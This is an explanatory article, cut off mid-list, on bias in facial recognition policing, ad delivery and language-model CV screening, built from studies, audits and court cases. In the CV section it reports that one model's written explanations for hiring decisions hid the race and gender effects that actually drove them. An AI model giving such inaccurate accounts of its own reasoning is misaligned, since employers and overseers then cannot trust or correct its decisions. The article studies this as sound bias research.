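At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers involved women. Black men had a lower rate than Asian men or women, so a single figure for each race would not have shown that Black women were most at risk. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 but 0.1% for those over 41.

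At a setting of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed 8.1% of the people it should have found. It correctly identified 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. Police using this setting would overlook Black suspects more often than white ones.

### Sixty women and one false match

These rates are based on small numbers of volunteers, who included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 98 Asian people and 168 white people. There were about ten searches per person, but photographs of the same woman tend to resemble the same strangers, so ten photographs of one woman provide much less information than photographs of ten women. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the 9.9% figure, so the true rate for Black women on this database could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Even 5% is far above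 the rate for Black men or for white people, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Journalists have reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. White women accounted for roughly 800 of the searches, so their false positive rate of 0.1% represents about one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. The ratio also changes with the threshold, from about 100 at 0.8 to 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.7. The ratios at the lower thresholds are steadier because they are based on more false matches.

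The laboratory's database also differed from the real one. It had about 30,000 photographs of each group, whereas white men account for 69% of the arrests in the police figures the laboratory used and Black women for 1%. If the national database had the same mix as the arrests, it would contain about 13 million photographs of white men and 190,000 of Black women. Most false matches are to someone of the same gender and ethnicity, so white men would have over 400 times as many potential lookalikes on file as in the test, and Black women about six times as many. The real gap in false positive rates could be much narrower than the test suggests, although both rates would probably be higher.

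### Who bears a false match

If police search for a burglar who has never been arrested, a false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. Anyone with a photograph on file runs this risk, including people whose photographs should have been deleted. Scotland's biometrics commissioner counted "hundreds of thousands" of illegally retained images, according to Computer Weekly, and a former commissioner for England and Wales put the number at probably several million.

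Who is falsely matched depends partly on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the mix of people in the searches matched the mix in arrests. The table shows the top result for each false positive at a threshold of 0.7.

| | Share of arrests, and so of searches | Share of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
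| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women had nine times their share of the false matches, and Asian men nearly four times theirs. However, the mix of searches affected the number of false matches more than these ratios did. If 1,000 searches for people not on file had been split equally among the six groups, the software would have produced about 126 false matches to Black women. With the mix found in arrests, the same software would have produced about 12. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

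Police officers are supposed to catch the false matches. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and then an investigator looks for other evidence. Comparing the faces is hard because the software has searched the whole database for the strangers who look most like the suspect. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after such a search and later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force still denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. US police have also arrested people based on false matches.

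### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The following month the council reversed its decision.

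At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. How much useful evidence police lost depends on how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications by only 7 percentage points. If the same had held for police searches, most of the lost leads would have been false, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly faced the camera. True matches to blurred security-camera frames score lower, so a strict threshold would discard more of them. In Scotland, poor custody photographs alone kept matches to 2% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

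In its documents, the council concedes that the stricter setting "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but complains about its effect on operations. To justify the reversal, police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count the correct ones. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London force's face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

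The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* puts correct identifications at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's table, the rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher only at lower thresholds. Police were therefore probably using a threshold at which the gaps between groups were large. The Home Office described the same gaps as occurring in "a limited set of circumstances".

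Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about it until about a week before the results came out. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

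### The replacement algorithm

By then the Home Office had bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Idemia's scores use a different scale, so its thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's. The correct photograph scored at least 3,981 when the volunteer was in the database, and no photograph scored above 3,051 when the volunteer was not. Any threshold between those two scores gave perfect results for every group.

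Gaps appeared when the laboratory deliberately chose worse thresholds. When the overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. This gap was far smaller than the old software's, which had rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a similar overall rate of 2.7%. The new software's racial differences in false positives were not statistically significant at any setting where the laboratory reported a test. A statistically significant gap in correct identifications returned at a very high threshold, where the rates were 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

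A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The test supports this only for a suitable threshold, and a perfect score on 401 people does not guarantee a perfect score in use. The test found no false match among 60 Black women, but up to 5% of Black women could still be falsely matched, even on the test database. A database 100 times as large will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest scores for wrong matches, while poor photographs will lower the scores for correct ones. Both effects narrow the gap between wrong and correct scores that made a perfect threshold possible. The test is still strong evidence that large racial gaps are avoidable, because the new software did better than the old on every group at once.

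### The inspection of November 2026

The government asked the police inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That share is higher than both the 56% before police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 and the 14% afterwards. The 74% figure does not show how many of the matches were correct.

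The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that the human checks were weaker than the Home Office had implied. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

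Police also did not always record their searches, which makes mistakes hard to count later. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025. This is less reassuring without complete records, because forces can report only the errors they have noticed.

Days before the inspectors reported, the government announced plans for a law on police use of the technology. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for the police and an independent body that can enforce standards.

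### Live cameras in Essex

Some forces also use live cameras, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using them, according to Parliament's research office, POST. When a live camera makes a false match, the passer-by bears the consequences. London police held Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, for about 30 minutes after one such mistake. Thompson later lost a High Court case, but Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying* that the judges ruled only on the legal questions he had raised.

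Essex police commissioned a field trial from researchers at the University of Cambridge. In Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past cameras that police operated from marked vans. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras identified about half of the people on the watchlist. Of those people, the cameras identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. The old database software, by contrast, missed Black people most often at its strictest threshold.

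False matches were rare in Essex. The cameras misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people were a quarter of the participants. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers reasonably called the result unlikely to be due to chance alone, but six people are too few to estimate how large the difference is.

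The National Physical Laboratory had tested the same technology and found no statistically significant difference in correct matches by race. The differences it did find were in the same direction as the other study's, with the software matching Black men most often and white men least often. A difference is not statistically significant when chance could plausibly explain it, which depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a camera spots 60% of Black people and 50% of white people on a watchlist. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about ten points, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each group, the standard error is about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

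Street conditions may also have contributed to the gap, because people move and look away and the light changes. Results can differ more between groups when a program finds only half of its targets than when it finds nearly all of them. The software's settings also matter, and experts told Wilding and Booth that adjusting them could probably correct the gap. The developer may also have trained the software too heavily on Black faces. If so, adding more faces from a neglected group to the training data can overcorrect.

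Essex police stopped using the cameras while they worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software. After further academic work, the force revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume using the cameras.

Error rates for live cameras can look tiny because few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and police counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one per 153,000 faces, according to Bot Mutiny. The trial also led to 122 arrests. If each correct alert had led to one arrest, 9 of 131 alerts, or 7%, would have been wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

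### Whom officers scan in South Wales

All these tests concern what happens after someone has chosen a face to search for. In South Wales, officers can photograph a person with a smartphone and check the face against custody photographs on the spot. Figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch show that officers chose 257 adults and 14 children for such scans in 2025. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those chosen, compared with 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

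The Guardian described ethnic minority people as four times as likely as white people to be chosen for scanning. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned and 7% of the population, a ratio of 3.4. For white people, the shares were 76% and 93%, a ratio of 0.82. The first ratio is 4.2 times the second. Using arrests instead of population reduces this figure to about 2.6. Population is a crude basis for comparison because most residents never give police a reason to scan them. Arrests are also an imperfect basis because they depend on the same officers' decisions about whom to stop. Chance does not plausibly explain either gap, since about 65 of the 271 people scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 30 expected from the arrest figures.

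The software did not cause this disparity, because officers choose whom to photograph before it compares any faces. Even an algorithm that made no errors would leave the 24% unchanged. If error rates were equal across groups, a group four times as likely to be scanned would still have four times as many false matches per head. In more than half of the scans, officers suspected the person of a crime, of being unlawfully at large or of breaching bail. To judge whether those suspicions were equally well founded for every group, the force would need to compare how often the scans confirmed them. The force has acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

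## Paired tests of job adverts, CV screening and chatbots

The South Wales totals could not show whether officers scanned people because of their ethnicity or for some other reason. Paired tests can answer that kind of question because the two cases in each pair differ only in a signal of race or gender. Decision-makers are inconsistent, so one pair proves little, and researchers often use thousands.

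Economists have long used paired tests on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under distinctively white names and some under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the callback rate was about 50% higher for white names (9.7%) than for Black names (6.5%). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent some 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

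Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they can hint at age. If an employer rejects "Lakisha" because the name suggests a poor background, a paired test will record the rejection as racial. The applicant loses the job either way, but the test cannot separate class prejudice from racial prejudice. Language models also split some names into more pieces than others, and that alone can affect the output. Using many names for each group reduces these problems, but the results still apply only to people whose names signal their race, and many Black Americans have names that do not.

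### Adverts for arrest records and executive jobs

For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for people's names and recorded the adverts Google placed beside the results. On Reuters.com, a name typical of Black people was 25% more likely than one typical of white people to bring up an advert suggesting the person had an arrest record. Such a gap would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

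An outsider could not tell which of several possible causes was responsible. Instant Checkmate, a company that placed such adverts, might have supplied more of the arrest wording for Black names, but its representatives told Sweeney that it gave Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, a likely explanation is that people clicked on the arrest wording more often when it appeared beside a Black name, and Google's software learned to show it there more often. Sweeney also considered whether Google's way of storing adverts for quick delivery played a part.

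Datta and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test for gender. Their software opened fresh browsers, set the gender in Google's advert settings to male or female, visited the same job sites and recorded the adverts that followed. Google showed adverts promising highly paid executive jobs much more often to the simulated men. The adverts were for a career-coaching service, though later accounts often wrongly describe them as job vacancies. Again, the advertiser's choices, Google's predictions or competition from other advertisers could have produced the gap.

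### How an auction skews an audience

To separate those causes, researchers had to place adverts themselves. Facebook sells each free advert slot by auction, and the bid is only part of what decides the winner. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

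The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The advert with the highest total value wins the slot. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Facebook choose the bids.

Suppose a timber company asks Facebook to show an advert to both men and women, and bids $1 per click. For simplicity, all quality scores are zero.

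| User | Bid | Predicted click rate | Total value | Best rival | Advert shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | $1.00 | 3% | 3 cents | 2.5 cents | Yes |
| Woman, lower prediction | $1.00 | 2% | 2 cents | 2.5 cents | No |
| Woman, same prediction, costlier slot | $1.00 | 3% | 3 cents | 3.5 cents | No |
| Woman, same prediction, costlier slot, higher bid | $1.50 | 3% | 4.5 cents | 3.5 cents | Yes |

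In the second row, Facebook predicts that the woman is somewhat less likely to click, so she does not see the advert. Because each auction has only one winner, a modest difference in predictions can become a large difference in who sees the job. In the third row, the prediction is the same as for the man, but other advertisers, such as cosmetics companies, have raised the price of reaching women. An advertiser with a small budget then reaches mostly men. In practice, rival bids vary from slot to slot, so audiences are seldom this one-sided.

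### Facebook adverts with neutral targeting

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to measure both effects. To test the effect of price, they ran the same advert for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets, but under 45% at high budgets. This supports an earlier suggestion by Lambrecht and colleagues, whose adverts for careers in science had reached more men than women even though women were more likely to click.

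They then kept the budget constant and varied the content. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics an audience that was over 90% female. The picture affected who saw the advert far more than the text did. The skew was present from the start, before users had much chance to respond. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, without any significant change in who was clicking.

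The speed suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. When the adverts targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for invisible pictures with stereotypically male content and about 45% men for those with stereotypically female content. Users could not have caused this difference, because they could not see what the pictures showed.

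Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The team used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, and uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reports where people see an advert, so the team could infer their race from their location. About a tenth of the views came from outside these areas and could not be classified.

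With this method they advertised eleven kinds of job, all at the same time, to the same people and with the same budget.

| Advert | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Timber jobs | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashiers | 85% female |
| Taxi drivers | 75% Black |
| Janitors | over 65% female, over 75% Black |

The timber and cashier figures are the most extreme that Ali and colleagues measured. Every advert faced the same competition, so price cannot explain the differences between them. The audiences for housing adverts also varied, from 51% to over 72% Black.

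These tests compare adverts shown to the same audience, not otherwise identical users. They show that Facebook's handling of the content skewed delivery, but not that a woman was less likely to see the timber advert than a man with the same interests and browsing history. Facebook's predictions of who would click may have been right on average. If fewer women click on timber jobs, an accurate click model will still keep the advert from women who would have applied, and the advertiser will probably never know.

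### Meta's repair

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that Meta's algorithms for housing adverts relied partly on information related to users' race and sex. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people similar to a chosen group, and agreed to build a system to make advert delivery more even. A court could oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

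The new system compares two groups: the people eligible to see an advert, weighted by how many adverts they normally see, and the people who actually see it. The measure is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and postcode. When the delivered audience differs from the eligible audience, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids for particular users in the same auction that caused the skew. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and 81% by estimated race, counting only adverts with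 more than 1,000 views.

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test. They ran each of six adverts twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without the label. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because running a housing advert without the label would have broken Facebook's rules. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance for gender needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

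The researchers did not know the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the repaired adverts. This may understate the repaired variances. But the audiences of very different adverts became more alike, which is hard to explain unless the system works.

With Meta's corrective system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching the same number of people cost 12% more. A hair-product advert expected to appeal mainly to Black women reached fewer people in both groups with the system on in four of six comparisons. Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

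The evidence is less encouraging for job adverts. Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, without the court's targets. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair-product advert's audience with no label, 55–60% with the employment or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label, which was close to the mix the system aimed for. This test used one advert on three audiences, which is too little to establish how the employment label affects adverts generally.

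The settlement's targets also allow compliance without much benefit. They are based on views instead of people, so showing an advert once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly even. They also give small and large adverts equal weight. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company could leave those adverts uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this.

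Rights bodies in the Netherlands and France have ruled against Meta over job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from a job site and advertised them on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. A lawyer for the complainants told Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 that Facebook showed jobs for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent such stereotyping, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects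 French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### CVs as vectors

CV screening affects who gets an interview. One common kind of screening software converts the job description and each CV into vectors, then ranks the CVs by how close their vectors are to that of the job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that do this. They changed the names on otherwise identical CVs and made more than three million comparisons between CVs and job descriptions. The models favoured white names in 85% of cases and female names in 11%, and CVs with Black men's names fared worst. In many cases, neither gender had a significant advantage.

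The 85% figure measures how often white names came out ahead, not by how much, so the gaps could be frequent but small. All three models derived from one older open model, Mistral-7B, and some of the test CVs contained little besides a name and a job title, as the education writer Downes points out. A name influences the vector more in such a short text than it would in two pages. The team had also not adjusted the models for recruitment, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), but a vendor might.

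In 2024, Bloomberg journalists had the chatbot model GPT-3.5 rank equally qualified CVs under different names. It put names distinctive to Black Americans at the top less often than others. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other CV studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none, though it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

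### Preferences for women and Black candidates

Newer tests often find the opposite preference. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs. It gave women higher scores than men but gave Black men lower scores. The differences were small, at 1–2%.

A tester who looks at race and gender separately can easily miss such a pattern. Suppose white men average 50 points, white women and Black women 52, and Black men 48. Black candidates then average 50 and white candidates 51, a gap of one point, although Black men score two points below white men and four below Black women.

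Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in interview rates between groups when they made the hiring task more realistic. They confirmed earlier findings that an instruction not to discriminate could remove most bias when the prompt was simple. They then kept the instruction and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. Mistral Small's gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. All the racial gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and all the gender gaps favoured women over men.

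Small changes made the gaps disappear and return. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the racial gap vanished. When the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it came back. (Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model there, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 CVs. None of its explanations for those CVs mentioned race or gender; they gave only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting someone.

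Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They averaged a model's internal numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for race. They then moved the model's internal numbers for every new CV to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction to word vectors, which left many associations in place. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions, so leftover associations matter less if they don't change a decision. The change also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

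### Fourteen models on the same pairs

Results are hard to compare across studies because each used its own CVs and prompts. Gao and colleagues gave the same task to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs at large US companies. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The model considered each candidate separately and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

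GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs, which therefore show no preference. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. A second comparison paired men with women.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
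| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5's racial gap is about as large as the one Kline and colleagues measured among human recruiters. No later model significantly favoured white or male names. The largest gaps in the opposite direction were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from a small Llama model, and 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026.

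A gap that favours Black or female applicants is still discrimination. If an employer acted on a model's answer and rejected a white man because of his name, he would have a disparate treatment claim under Title VII, just as a Black woman would.

### Why the tests disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training that companies give models after they have learned from web text first shifted the models' preferences from white and male names towards Black and female ones, and then, as methods improved, towards neutrality. The race and gender gaps tended to move together, as they would if the same training affected both. But GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the panel, so it is the only evidence for the older pattern. Gao and colleagues also did not compare one model before and after the extra training, which would test their explanation directly.

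Every prompt that Karvonen and Marks used in their comparisons warned against discrimination, and the gaps varied with the wording of the warning, reaching 15 points in one combination. The warnings may have led some models to overcorrect, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues gave no warning and still found gaps in the same direction, though much smaller. Karvonen and Marks also suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture contributed, but removing it made little difference.

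Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. A model that tends to pick the first CV will seem to favour white candidates if the tester always lists them first. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which used 620 CVs and nine open models, warns that many audits do not check for such effects. Testers can swap the order or, like Gao and colleagues, show one CV at a time. Comparing a named CV with an anonymous one can also mislead. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored a weak CV lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. A tester who tried only Black names would have reported racial bias. *FAIRE* (2025) found a similar penalty for every racial group in two of five models.

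The question a tester asks can also change which group a model favours. In November 2026 Keita and colleagues published a test of five models, most of them older, on 2,484 CVs. They made twelve versions of each CV, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked the models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, whether the prompt told it to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The gap ranged from 1% to 2.8%. Race differences were less consistent.

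Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and the female ones with words such as "empathetic". When the male and female versions of 300 CVs used the same description, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay. A model could predict lower pay for women because women earn less on average, and still select them for interview more often. An employer who used the estimate to set an offer would carry the existing pay gap into the next job.

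Some tests find that names have little effect. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study, found that a model put minimal weight on gender and ethnicity when scoring candidates. But even a small weight can change the outcome for candidates near the cut-off. If an employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, an extra half-point would get a candidate on 69.8 an interview.

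### African American English

All these tests signal race through a name or an explicit detail. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect instead. They took pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, for example "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They showed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one text at a time and asked about the speaker without mentioning race.

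In one task, the models chose adjectives to describe a speaker. For speakers of African American English, they leaned towards adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments. When researchers asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more positive answers. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots polite, improved these direct answers but didn't remove the prejudice against the dialect, so the gap between the direct answers and the dialect results grew. Bai and colleagues later found a similar split between explicit answers and hidden associations.

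In other tasks, the models had to make decisions about speakers. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the crime was murder and the choice was between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively.

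No real court decides a case on one unrelated sentence, so the percentages do not estimate trial outcomes. Dialect probably had more influence because the models had no other evidence, just as a name has more influence when a CV is short. Dialect can also suggest class or schooling as well as race. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results of name tests have since reversed, but this does not show that dialect bias has gone, because Gao and colleagues changed only names. A model trained to treat Black names well could still mark down a cover letter written in African American English.

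### From a model to an employer's product

Ali and colleagues tested Facebook's live service, but the CV experiments tested models with prompts that researchers had written. An employer's product may work differently. It may remove names, score each skill separately, use a model that the vendor has adjusted, or pass the results to a recruiter. Adding a company description or an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates can create a gap of several points, so results from one prompt don't reliably predict how a product with a different prompt will behave. Karvonen and Marks also typically left out detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include.

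Removing names from CVs does not guarantee that a product ignores race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Beyond the Name* cites evidence that the languages listed on a CV can reveal a candidate's background almost perfectly.

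Vendors' assurances are weak evidence. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research by Raghavan and colleagues that found companies selling hiring tools often could not substantiate their claims of reducing bias. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday concerns a widely used product. Researchers could also send paired applications through employers' websites, as Kline and colleagues did. This would measure what happens to real applicants, but where a recruiter makes the final choice, researchers would need the software's scores to separate its effect from the recruiter's.

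## Wrongful arrests, a leaked hiring tool and lawsuits

The CV experiments measured how models treated invented candidates, while case reports concern real people. A well-documented case can establish that someone was harmed and which decisions led to the harm. If bank records show that a woman was 1,200 miles away when a theft happened, the software that matched her face to the thief's was wrong, however accurate it is on average. But one case cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and it can seldom show that race or gender caused them, because there is no otherwise identical person of another race or gender to compare.

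### Amazon's CV tool

The best-known case of gender bias in hiring software became public through a leak. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh started work in 2014 and built about 500 models for particular jobs and places. It trained them on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

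By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave higher ratings to CVs with verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers made the models ignore the terms they had identified, but could not guarantee that the models would not use other proxies for gender. Gonen and Goldberg later found the same weakness in word vectors that had been corrected for gender bias.

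A shortage of women among the CVs would not by itself lead a model trained to predict hiring to mark down the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 90 of the men and 10 of the women. A CV containing the word then has the same 10% chance of success as any other, so marking it down would not improve the model's predictions. If the company hires only 5 of the women, the word is associated with a lower chance of being hired. A model that instead scored how closely a CV resembled past CVs might mark the word down just because it was rare. Dastin did not report what label Amazon used, so the case does not show whether the models copied recruiters' prejudice or learned from a set of CVs that came mostly from men.

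Dastin relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had seen its recommendations. Nobody outside the company has tested the models. They also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The story is good evidence that a large company's own records can produce a model biased against women, but it does not establish that any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

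### From a grainy image to a cell

Wrongful arrests are better documented because they produce warrants and court files. The arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, was one of the first to become public. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the city of Detroit on his behalf.

1. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A camera filmed him, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the image as grainy and badly lit, and the man was not looking at the camera.
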